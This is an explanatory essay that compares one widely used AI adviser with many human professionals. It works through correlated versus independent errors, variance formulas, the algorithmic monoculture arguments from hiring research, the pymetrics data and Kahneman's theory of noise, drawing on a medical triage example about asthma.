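# One AI adviser or many human professionals: repeated errors versus independent errors

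## What it means for advisers' errors to be independent, correlated or cancelled out

An AI adviser is a model that people ask for guidance they would otherwise get from a doctor, lawyer or financial planner. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people ask its chatbot health questions each week. A fault built into a model recurs in every consultation of the same kind, while different human professionals make partly different mistakes. People disagree about whether this makes one widely used model more dangerous than many equally accurate professionals, partly because they use words like "independent" and "cancel out" loosely.

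Suppose 10,000 patients with worsening asthma and early signs of respiratory failure ask for advice in a year. All of them should go to an emergency department immediately. If they see thousands of different doctors, most of the doctors will send them to hospital, but a few who are tired, rushed or misled by a patient who plays down the symptoms will tell them to wait. If all 10,000 ask one model, the answers will be much more alike, so the model might get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong.

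The asthma patient comes from a study described in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Researchers gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, 60 clinical scenarios and varied the patient's circumstances in 16 ways, for a total of 960 conversations. The tool did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke, but it recommended too little urgency in more than half of the cases that physicians had judged to be emergencies. In one asthma scenario, it listed early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation and still advised waiting. The researchers tested the early 2026 version, and OpenAI has since put newer models behind its health answers, so the failure rate is out of date, but the kind of failure is still a useful example.

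### The terms

Two advisers make *independent errors* if one adviser's being wrong on a case does not make the other's being wrong on it more likely. Agreement between them is a poor test of this. Two good doctors agree most of the time because both are right, so the comparison has to hold the correct answer fixed and look only at the mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, are careful about this when they discuss hiring algorithms: given the true ranking of the candidates, one algorithm's ranking should carry no information about another's. (*Algorithmic monoculture* is a state in which many decisions of one kind rest on the same or similar algorithms.)

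*Error correlation* measures, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, how much more often two advisers are wrong on the same cases than chance would predict. At 0 their errors are independent, and at 1 they are wrong on exactly the same cases, which requires equal error rates. *motifDiverge* (2014), a paper on comparing DNA sequences, derives the maximum correlation between two yes/no trials with different success rates, neither above one half.

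*Bias* is the average error shared across judgments, and *noise* is the unwanted scatter of judgments around that average. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book on noise made this distinction familiar. Bias only makes sense for errors that have a direction. In forecasting, a probability can be too high or too low. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) took 568 yes/no questions about future events and subtracted the outcome (1 or 0) from the probability that each of three AI models had given. The models, all from the GPT-4o generation, overestimated the chance of "yes" by an average of between 7 and 14 percentage points. In triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, *under-triage* means advising less urgent care than the case needs, and *over-triage* means advising more urgent care than it needs.

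A *blind spot* is a type of case that an adviser gets wrong every time or nearly every time. A doctor who never learned to recognise some rare disease has a blind spot for it, but will miss it only in their own patients. A *shared error* occurs when the first adviser and the one meant to check its advice both get the same case wrong.

*Calibration* is the match between an adviser's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated adviser is "90% sure" of each of a hundred answers, about ninety should be correct. Spiro's models were poorly calibrated in the middle of the scale. When they put an event at about 50%, it usually happened less than half the time. An adviser can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for one type of patient. Calibration matters for advice mostly because of *referral*. An adviser's *referral threshold* is the estimated risk above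 which it sends a person to someone better placed to help. Suppose a model refers anyone whose risk of a serious outcome it puts above 1%. If it estimates our asthma patient's risk at 0.5% when the true figure is 5%, every patient who fits that description stays at home, even though the threshold is sensible. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 15% of US adults said they use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

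### What "cancel" can mean

People who say that human errors cancel out may have any of three things in mind.

Saying that errors cancel out may mean that opposite errors average out in a total. If one doctor sends home an asthma patient who needed a hospital bed and another admits a patient who only had a cold, the number of beds in use is still correct. This is the "wisdom of crowds" idea, and Spiro says it requires individual errors to be roughly independent and unbiased, because correlated errors accumulate in the total. It works well for quantities that somebody pools, such as a forecast or the expected demand for beds. But a patient normally acts on one doctor's advice, not on the average of many doctors' advice.

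People who say that errors cancel out may mean that a second adviser catches what the first one missed. For example, a pharmacist queries a dose, or a second doctor sees the same patient the next morning and sends them to hospital. Discussing hospitals that use a language model as a second reader, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that a second reader reduces error only insofar as it fails differently from the first.

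Or they may mean only that the yearly number of errors stays predictable. If thousands of doctors independently miss a small share of their cases, this year's total will be close to last year's, so insurers and hospitals can plan for it.

Errors that cancel out across many patients don't help the person who got the bad advice. An asthma patient wrongly told to stay at home is no better off because a stranger went to hospital needlessly, or because the national number of errors matched the forecast. The only kind of cancelling that helps the patient is catching, where somebody looks at the same patient again in time to prevent the harm. So "human errors cancel out" is a weak reason for any particular patient to prefer a human adviser, unless it means that another human will check the advice.

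### How many errors to expect

Correlation leaves the expected number of errors unchanged. If each of *n* consultations has a chance *p* of going wrong, the expected number of errors is *np*, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. A million consultations at a 2% error rate give 20,000 expected errors, whether one model or many doctors handle them. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) similarly uses a distribution for correlated events among infected people in which the mean is the number of people times the average probability, and a separate parameter controls how much the count varies.

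Correlation between a widely used model's errors does not change how many errors to expect from it. If the model's error rate is 1% and the doctors' is 2%, the model will make half as many errors on average, however correlated its errors are.

What correlation does change is how far the actual number can stray from the expected one. The variance of the total has two parts. Each consultation contributes *p*(1−*p*) of its own, which makes *np*(1−*p*). Then every ordered pair of different consultations, of which there are *n*(*n*−1), contributes ρ*p*(1−*p*), where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. Adding the parts gives

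variance of the error count = *np*(1−*p*)[1 + (*n*−1)ρ]

*Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* gives the same variance in different notation and mentions uses for such models, from affected fetuses in a litter to loan defaults in a credit portfolio.

With a million consultations, a 2% error rate and ρ = 0, the variance is 19,600 and the standard deviation is its square root, 140. The year's total number of errors will almost certainly fall between 19,500 and 20,500. Even a small correlation of ρ = 0.01 increases the bracket from 1 to about 10,000, and the standard deviation a hundredfold, to about 14,000. The expected number of errors is still 20,000, but a total of 5,000 or 45,000 would not be very surprising.

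### What the correlation runs over

A model either has a blind spot or it doesn't, but we can still assign probabilities to its errors because we don't know which ones the deployed model has. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), which is about letting an AI system attempt the same problem many times, explains that the attempts are independent once the hidden success rate is fixed. The correlation between them, ρ, comes entirely from uncertainty about that rate, and equals the rate's variance divided by *p*(1−*p*), where *p* is its mean. For a mean error rate of 2%, ρ = 0.01 means that our uncertainty about the model's true error rate has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points.

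Blind spots can produce exactly this figure. Suppose the million consultations are divided into 100 types of patient, with 10,000 consultations for each type, and the asthma patients are one type. Suppose also that the model gets each type either entirely right or entirely wrong, and that each type has a 2% chance of being a blind spot. On average, the model has two blind spots and makes 20,000 errors. But about 13% of such models have no blind spots, and about 5% have five or more, which means at least 50,000 errors. The standard deviation is 14,000, the same as the formula gives for ρ = 0.01. For the asthma patients alone, the expected number of errors is 200, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000.

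Suppose now that the doctors have blind spots of the same size. Each of 1,000 doctors sees 1,000 patients, ten of every type, and has a separate random set of blind spots, two on average. The expected total is again 20,000, but the standard deviation is only about 440. Each doctor is as uneven as the model, but the total is steady because different doctors have different blind spots. This result depends on the blind spots being independent, which isn't safe to assume about people who read the same textbooks. Hedden and Raghavan make the same objection to models of hiring in which every decision-maker errs independently, since humans share a culture, overlapping information and some well-documented biases.

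The uncertainty also shrinks once somebody measures the model's error rate in use. A model with a true error rate of 3.5% will make about 35,000 errors each year, as long as the mix of patients stays the same and the developer doesn't change the model. A measured model is therefore more predictable than the standard deviation of 14,000 suggests, because that figure describes the uncertainty before anyone has measured it. Each update brings some of that uncertainty back.

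The same arithmetic applies to the ChatGPT Health test. Answers to sixteen versions of one asthma scenario will tend to be right or wrong together, so 960 conversations about 60 scenarios are weaker evidence than 960 unrelated cases would be.

### When two advisers are both wrong

For catching, the relevant number is the chance that two advisers are wrong about the same person. If both have error rate *p*, that chance is

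*p*² + ρ*p*(1−*p*)

The *p*² term is the value under independence, and correlation adds the rest. *Markov counting models for correlated binary responses* (2013) has an equivalent expression. In the variance formula, ρ was the correlation between errors for two different patients who consulted the same model, but here it is the correlation, across patients, between the errors of two advisers who look at the same patient. A model can have a high value of one and a low value of the other.

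If two advisers are each wrong in 2% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.04% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 1, both are wrong in 2% of cases, so the second opinion adds nothing.

| Error correlation between the two advisers | Chance that the second is wrong when the first is | People in a million whom both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 400 |
| 0.01 | 3% | 596 |
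| 0.1 | 12% | 2,360 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 10,200 |
| 1 | 100% | 20,000 |

When errors are rare, the correlation coefficient is a misleading guide to how well a safeguard works. With a correlation of only 0.1, the second adviser still catches 88% of the first one's misses, but both advisers miss nearly six times as many people as they would if their errors were independent.

Amoei and colleagues give a worked example with less accurate readers. In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong on 8%, only the model on 6%, and both on 1.5%. The clinician therefore errs on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases. The audit finds 2.1 times that rate, though the correlation is only about 0.10. Showing that errors *are* independent also takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital set a limit on shared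 errors, for example 1.2 times the independent rate, and check whether the audit's whole margin of error lies below it. If the margin straddles the limit, the audit was too small, and the hospital has to examine more cases or restrict its use of the model. At the example's error rates, a truly independent pair would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

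Correlation of this kind can arise without a common flaw in the advisers, if some cases are harder for all of them. Suppose a fifth of cases are difficult, and two advisers with nothing in common each err on 10% of those and on none of the rest. Each has an overall error rate of 2%, yet they are both wrong in 0.2% of cases, five times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Amoei and colleagues point to a 1986 software experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 independently written versions of one program each went through a million tests. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

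### When correlation matters

Correlation between advisers' errors affects expected harm when some patients consult more than one adviser or seek advice more than once, when some errors do more damage than others, or when some errors get corrected. Otherwise it makes no difference.

People can avoid an adviser's error by asking more than once, but this works less well when advisers share the same errors. Three independent advisers, each with a 2% error rate, would all fail the same person 8 times in a million, while three copies of one adviser with fixed blind spots would do so 20,000 times in a million. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the chance that several models all fail the same person, and separates two sources of failure. Some errors come from randomness in the learning procedure, and running it again on the same data can give a better answer.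 Others come from the data. If the training data contain no members of a small group, every model trained on them may fail that group, and running the procedure again hardly helps. Suppose the group makes up one person in a thousand and the training sample has a thousand people. The sample will miss the group about 37% of the time, and reducing that to 1% takes between four and five times as much data. The mathematics is about training classifiers, so it applies only loosely to chatbots, but patients who open a new chat and ask again face much the same question of whether the error will repeat.

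Correlation also matters when harm grows faster than the number of errors. If each missed emergency hurts one patient, an even chance of zero or 40,000 misses has the same expected harm as a steady 20,000. But harm might grow with the square of the number of errors, for example if wrongly reassured patients all arrived later at the same overfull hospitals. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.01 in the million consultations would then increase expected harm by 49%, with no change in the expected number of errors. Finance fits this pattern better than most of medicine, where bad advice, about asthma for example, mostly affects only the patient who receives it. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), on AI agents in financial markets, describes how correlated agents act on a market they all share, so their errors can compound over time.

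Correlation also affects who bears the errors. If people each seek advice 50 times in their lives, with a 2% error rate and independent errors, the average person gets one piece of bad advice and roughly a third of people get none. If the errors instead follow something permanent about the person, such as a rare condition that the model always gets wrong, the total could be the same but with 2% of people getting bad advice all 50 times and everyone else never getting any. Most people would find the second arrangement less fair, and it may also do more damage if one bad answer makes the next more dangerous.

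Researchers who study hiring call a version of this systemic exclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as one worker being rejected from every job because all the employers use the same algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan aren't convinced by this worry. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. If three candidates compete for two jobs and all rankings are equally likely, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out either way. This is a good reply for hiring, but it depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Correct diagnoses aren't limited in this way, and sending one asthma patient to hospital doesn't normally mean that another gets the wrong advice. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared ranking would likely exclude more people where no such limit applies,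 and give film awards as an example. They leave medicine to future work.

Correlated errors may be easier or harder to find than independent ones. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination might be easier to detect when every outcome goes back to a single algorithm, and the same could hold for 10,000 identical pieces of bad advice about asthma. But Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to treat disagreement between clinician and model as a warning, and people who all consult the same model may never get that warning. Much then depends on how quickly the developer finds and fixes the error, since one fix can correct a shared error but not 10,000 scattered misses by different doctors. If a blind spot affects 10,000 patients a year, or about 190 a week, a developer who fixes it within five weeks prevents nine-tenths of that year's errors.

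## The case against relying on one shared model

Critics of algorithmic monoculture argue that sharing one algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm is accurate. Some argue that several firms can make worse decisions after they all switch to the same, more accurate algorithm. Others argue that a single algorithm can turn the same person away everywhere, and that high average accuracy doesn't excuse this. Most of this work is about hiring, so both arguments need checking before anyone applies them to medical or legal advice.

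### How a more accurate ranking can produce worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even in ordinary conditions. People often compare algorithmic monoculture to farming, where one disease can destroy a crop that is all of one variety, but this comparison suggests that a shared algorithm is fine until something unusual happens.

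In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that both firms can use. The evaluators are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking, including the same mistakes.

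Suppose there are three candidates, worth 200, 100 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Suppose also that errors follow the Mallows model, a standard model in which each extra pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2 for the human evaluators and about 2.17 for the algorithm, an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

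| | Rival uses a human evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human evaluator | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

A firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both firms adopt it and get 123.6 each, when they would have got 124.1 each if both had kept their human evaluators.

This is partly because the best candidate is more likely to go unhired when both firms use the same ranking. The shared ranking puts that person last 12.7% of the time, and then neither firm hires them. With two human evaluators, the figure is only 11.6%, because if one firm overlooks the best candidate, the other still judges them independently. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but not by enough to make up for losing the second judgment.

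The general theorem needs two conditions. The first is that a committee that has hired its top-ranked candidate and has a second job to fill does better by ranking everyone afresh than by taking the next name on its list. The second is that a firm does better when the rival hiring before it uses a less accurate ranking, because that rival leaves better candidates behind.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own evaluator, because a ranking independent of the rival's is valuable. As the algorithm's accuracy gradually increases, the firm reaches a point where it does equally well with either. At that point, it would do better with its evaluator if the rival also went back to a human, because the rival would be a weaker competitor. So both firms would gain if both used humans. If the algorithm becomes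 very slightly more accurate, each firm has a strict reason to adopt it, but both remain worse off than if both used humans. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

The loss is usually small. In the example above it is about 0.5%. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates and normally distributed errors, it is about 4%. In another, with three firms, the value of each hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They can construct extreme cases in which the total value of the hires goes from positive to negative, but they also describe a common model of ranking in which sharing an algorithm makes no difference. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the humans, everyone gains from sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and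 concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

The theorem refutes the assumption that an algorithm that is more accurate for each user must be better for all of them together, but it doesn't establish that shared algorithms do much damage. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that the loss might be hard to notice because nothing visibly breaks.

### Being failed by everyone

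Kleinberg and Raghavan focus on the harm to firms, while other critics focus on the harm to applicants. One employer with an odd criterion does limited harm to the applicants it rejects, because they can apply to employers with different criteria. Applicants lose that option when employers share a screening tool. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) credits Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman with the argument that this "systemic exclusion" is unfair to the people it affects even if the tool is accurate overall.

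Much of the argument's force comes from the difference between one chance and none. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, imagine three companies and ten excellent candidates. If all three companies wrongly reject the same two people, those two have no job. If each company wrongly rejects a different two, the error rate is still 20%, but nobody is left without an offer. Getting one offer instead of none usually matters much more than getting two instead of one. (The example assumes that the companies have room for everyone they accept, and Hedden and Raghavan's objection is that employers normally don't.)

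Jain and colleagues make this argument using the idea of bottlenecks, which they take from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin. They describe a society in which being a warrior is the only desirable job and one test at age sixteen decides who gets it. Even if every child had the same training, someone who would fight well but didn't do well on that test would lose everything. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities or controls access to them more strictly. Jain and colleagues conclude that a fair society needs several ways of assessing people as well as several kinds of opportunity.

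Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed measuring shared failure by dividing its observed rate by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. Amoei and colleagues' audit of a clinician and a model used the same ratio. In the 2022 experiments, training systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Building them on the same foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how the researchers adapted it. Two products built on the same model may therefore fail partly different people.

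Bommasani and colleagues accept that human employers can also reject the same people, since they share many social biases. But they cite a finding that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant turned away by one of the most biased firms had a better chance elsewhere.

### Choosing partly at random

Creel's preferred remedy is to make some decisions by lottery. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) bases the proposal on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. If two patients need the same kidney and their chances of survival are 51% and 49%, always choosing the patient with the higher chance gives the other no chance of getting it, despite an almost equal claim. A lottery weighted by the strength of each claim gives both a chance.

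A lottery between a patient with a 99% chance of survival and one with a 1% chance could pick the second, which would be awful. So Jain and colleagues suggest a partial lottery, which gives some of the places to the strongest candidates and draws lots for the rest among people near the cut-off. In one simulation, such a lottery reduced the expected value of decision-makers' choices by about 2%. When there were more than two decision-makers, it also reduced the share of people rejected by all of them by more than 20%. In an analysis of data on unemployed people in Switzerland, drawing lots for half the places on a support programme reduced the share of participants who really needed it by only 0.8%.

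Human inconsistency already makes decisions vary somewhat, but Jain and colleagues don't think it is a good substitute. People's biases still concentrate bad outcomes on some groups, and nothing ensures that someone with a stronger claim gets a better chance.

### Repeated rejection at 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to test the exclusion argument on real algorithmic decisions across many employers. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

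Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. The company trains its models to tell an employer's current staff in a role from random people in its database. Each model then either recommends an applicant or doesn't. On average, 41.8% of applications got no recommendation. The researchers count these as rejections because a hiring manager is unlikely to look at them.

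Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 21 people, got no recommendation from any of them. This group is small because 84% of all applicants applied to only one position. The group who applied to four is larger and more informative, and 10% of them got no recommendation. If rejections were independent and happened at the average rate, about 3% would have got none. People who apply to four positions may not face the average rate, but the researchers also made a more careful comparison using each position's rejection rate. For every number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere they applied than would be expected if rejections were independent.

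Some of this was inevitable because 42 models served more than one employer, but few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers. More often, different models probably gave similar weight to the same game results, which pymetrics stores and reuses for 330 days.

The researchers then tested whether people could avoid being rejected everywhere by applying more widely. They ran 939 applicants through 495 models each, and even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52. Since nobody applies for every job, the researchers also drew random samples from the models each applicant might plausibly encounter, based on where similar applicants had applied. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of universal rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

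Bommasani and colleagues compare these results with an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every employer ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. Some of those employers probably used algorithms too, but likely from different vendors. This suggests that the extra repetition comes from sharing one vendor, not just from screening in general.

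The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing apart from characteristics such as race, gender and age. Real applicants differ in ability, so good employers who judged them separately would still tend to reject the same people. The pymetrics data include no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they show that rejections are correlated but not that errors are. Someone rejected from ten jobs may have been wrongly rejected each time, or may have been unsuitable for all of them.

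The absolute numbers are also fairly close. In the experiment, 3.2% of the fictitious applicants who applied to ten positions got no callback, compared with 4% who got no recommendation from pymetrics. The experiment's employers rejected a larger share of applications, so if decisions were independent, we would expect more applicants to be rejected everywhere in the experiment than by pymetrics. A callback is also worth more than a recommendation, which only gets an application in front of a human.

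An adviser's average accuracy could hide bad performance on some kinds of case, just as the study's pooled results hid racial disparities in some positions. Under US guidelines, regulators may investigate if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. Every racial group passed this test when the researchers pooled all the positions, but 10.6% of individual positions failed it for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

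### Earlier evidence from commercial models

Toups and colleagues studied systems that are now badly out of date, but their study, unlike the hiring study, had correct answers to compare the outputs with. Their data came from a 2020–2022 audit of commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The systems recognised spoken commands, judged emotions in photographs of faces, or classified text as positive or negative. The researchers compared three systems for each task.

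On all 11 datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one speech dataset, their error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%. With independent errors, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%.

Improving a system rarely helped with the cases that every system failed. When one of the three systems became more accurate, only about 10% of the cases it newly got right were ones that both others had failed, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have fixed. One update to Amazon's system for judging text fixed 78 cases that all three had failed, but the system also began failing 78 others that the other two were already failing. Its overall accuracy rose, but the number of cases that all three failed stayed the same. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023),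 Creel points out that companies may not know that their systems are all failing the same people.

The part of the study closest to medical advice compared two dermatology models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. Biopsies had established which lesions were malignant. Both pairs failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent, but the dermatologists did so more than the models. This counts against the assumption that human errors are independent and machine errors aren't.

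On the darkest skin, the two models both failed 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, while on the lightest skin they both failed 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' tendency to fail together didn't vary significantly with skin tone. Two models and two doctors are far too few to settle how models and doctors compare in general, but the result illustrates how a second model can be least useful to the patients who most need it.

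Difficult cases explain some of the pattern. The models' errors coincided about as often as expected by chance on images that both dermatologists got right, but the models tended to fail together on images that both dermatologists got wrong.

### Does any of this apply to advice?

The hiring theorem mostly doesn't apply to advice. It depends on firms competing for the same people, so that one firm's good choice leaves the other with a worse selection. If both firms in the example above could hire the same candidate, each would get 147.2 on average with the algorithm and 142.9 with a human evaluator, and the paradox would disappear. Most advice is like this, because one person getting a correct answer doesn't stop another from getting it too.

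*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) applies the argument against relying on one shared model to legal decisions, including the comparison with Braess's paradox in road traffic. I don't think traffic is a good analogy for most legal work.

Drivers on the same road slow each other down, but a court that reads a statute correctly doesn't make it harder for other courts to do the same. The paper's broader concern, that many legal bodies could fail at once, doesn't depend on competition or on the traffic analogy.

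Some advice puts the people who follow it in competition with each other. If one model tells millions of people to buy the same shares, apply for the same jobs or book the same specialist, something like the theorem could apply. The value of a fresh judgment also applies to advice, but only if somebody makes that judgment about the same patient.

The exclusion argument carries over better, but only to people who ask more than once. Suppose a model wrongly tells an asthma patient to wait. The next day the patient still feels ill and describes the same symptoms to the same model, or to another app built on it. The patient is then much like an applicant whose stored game results go to one similar model after another. Hearing the same answer again may also make the patient more confident in it, even though it adds very little evidence.

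Advice usually constrains people less than a hiring algorithm does, because a patient can ignore a chatbot and go to hospital, while an applicant can't ignore a rejection. This changes if an insurer or clinic uses the model to decide who gets an appointment. However, rejected applicants know they have to try elsewhere. A patient who has been wrongly reassured may see no reason to, so the remedy of making 25 attempts instead of 10 isn't much use.

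Lotteries in their original form do not work well when applied to advice. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal trials from their proposal because a court should judge each defendant on the facts, not against other defendants. The same reasoning applies to a patient with a suspected emergency. Fairness does not entitle anyone to a random answer when everyone can have a correct one.

Choosing at random between equally accurate *models* is more promising. Suppose five models each fail a different 2% of patients, every time. If everyone uses the same model, 2% of patients get a wrong answer however often they ask. If each question goes to a randomly chosen model, the average error rate is still 2%, but only 0.08% of patients who ask three times would get three wrong answers. The benefit shrinks if the models tend to fail the same patients, and if one model is clearly more accurate than the rest,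 randomising gives some patients worse advice.

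## The case for one consistent model over many inconsistent professionals

Critics of shared algorithms value variety among advisers, because a person whom one adviser fails may do better with the next. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein think much of this variety is harmful. In their book on noise, they argue that inconsistent judgments among professionals cause as much error as bias does, and that hardly anyone notices the inconsistency. Defenders of shared algorithms add that one algorithm can combine many people's judgments, and that a biased algorithm is easier to fix than biased people. These arguments make a strong case for a single consistent adviser, although some of that case depends on features of hiring that medical advice lacks.

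### Why opposite errors don't offset each other

The book's best-known evidence comes from an insurance company. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'* describes a 2015 study in which Kahneman had 48 of the company's underwriters, who set premiums, each price the same series of cases. Executives expected the prices to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, it was 43%. Kahneman and his co-authors also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much expert judgments vary, and the median guess was again 10%.

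Kahneman explains the measure in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). He picks two underwriters at random and divides the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. Premiums of $9,500 and $16,700, for example, differ by $7,200, which is 55% of their average.

These differences don't even out over thousands of policies. If the right price is about $13,000, the insurer charges the first client too little to cover the risk and probably loses the second to a competitor.

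The audit had no correct prices to compare with the underwriters' prices, so we can't use it to judge whether the underwriters were right on average. But noise can be measured without correct prices. Sibony told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro in *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that if two doctors give you different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong.

The book expresses the argument in an equation, which Kahneman described to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, as "completely trivial" but extremely important:

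mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. The equation holds because each error equals *b* + *d*, where *b* is the average error, or bias, and *d* is the deviation from it. The square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². The deviations average zero, so the middle term disappears when we average over all the judgments. That leaves bias² plus the average of *d*², which is noise².

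Suppose the correct premium is $12,000 and four underwriters quote $9,000, $11,000, $13,000 and $15,000. In thousands of dollars, their errors are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so their bias is zero and their mean squared error is 5. An algorithm that always quotes $14,000 has a bias of 2 and no noise, so its mean squared error is 4. By this measure the algorithm is better, even though it overcharges every client. It would stay better until its bias reached about $2,240.

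The ranking reverses if we care about the total error. Over 1,000 such policies, the algorithm overcharges by $2 million. If the underwriters' errors are independent, they mostly offset each other, and the total is typically off by only about $70,000. An insurer might reasonably worry more about the $2 million. But a patient acts on one piece of advice, so for most advice the error in each case matters, and the noise argument applies fully to medicine too.

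### What becoming consistent would remove

*Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein's summary of the book, divides noise into three kinds. Level noise occurs because some judges are harsher than others across the board. Occasion noise occurs because the same judge may decide differently when tired or in a bad mood. Pattern noise, which Sibony and Sunstein think is often the largest, occurs because judges respond differently to particular kinds of case. *Precision in the Face of Noise* applies the same scheme to cancer doctors who mark out the area for radiotherapy. One doctor may always mark larger areas than a colleague, while another may differ from colleagues only on certain tumours.

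A doctor's personal blind spots are a form of pattern noise. So the differences between doctors that give a patient a second chance with another doctor are part of what Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein want to remove.

Removing noise also works differently when the advice is yes or no. Suppose an asthma patient needs a hospital, but 10% of doctors would tell the patient to stay at home. If we count "go" as 1 and "stay" as 0, the doctors' average answer is 0.9. Bias² is 0.01 and noise² is 0.09, which add up to the error rate of 10%. Nearly all the error is noise, and an adviser that always gave the majority's answer would eliminate it. But if 70% of doctors would tell the patient to stay at home, that adviser would give every such patient the wrong advice. An insurer can remove the scatter in its premiums without changing their average, but a yes-or-no answer has no middle value, so consistency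 helps only if the consistent answer is right.

Another argument for consistency is fairness. An excerpt from the book in Marketplace's *When noise influences decision making* (2021) describes a study of asylum cases randomly assigned to judges. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, argues that algorithms prevent such unequal treatment by eliminating noise. This argument is compatible with the case for partial lotteries. Supporters of those lotteries want to draw lots among people with similar claims, whereas the asylum judges gave such people very different chances without anyone having decided that they should.

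Sibony and Sunstein call algorithms noise-free because the same inputs should produce the same outputs. That is true of a fixed formula for pricing insurance but not of most chatbots. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a critical review of the book, objects that the book treats machine learning like traditional programming, in which a person writes out every rule. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), language models grading answers agreed with their own verdicts 86% of the time when they repeated the task at a setting that allows some randomness. They agreed with each other's verdicts 76% of the time. A chatbot may well be more consistent than a thousand doctors, but we can't assume so without measuring it.

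Kahneman and Sibony also recommend reducing noise by averaging several independent judgments. If the insurer averaged the quotes of four underwriters with independent errors, noise² in the example would fall from 5 to 1.25, well below the algorithm's mean squared error of 4. But the insurer would have to pay four people to do one job, and few patients can get four doctors to look at an ordinary complaint. The noise argument therefore favours one model over one randomly assigned professional, but not over a panel.

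### When the number of places is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan's reply to the exclusion argument depends on the number of jobs being fixed. In that case, an applicant rejected by one firm may still be hired by another, even if all firms use the same ranking. Once the first firm hires its favourite, that person is unavailable, and the runner-up may get the next job.

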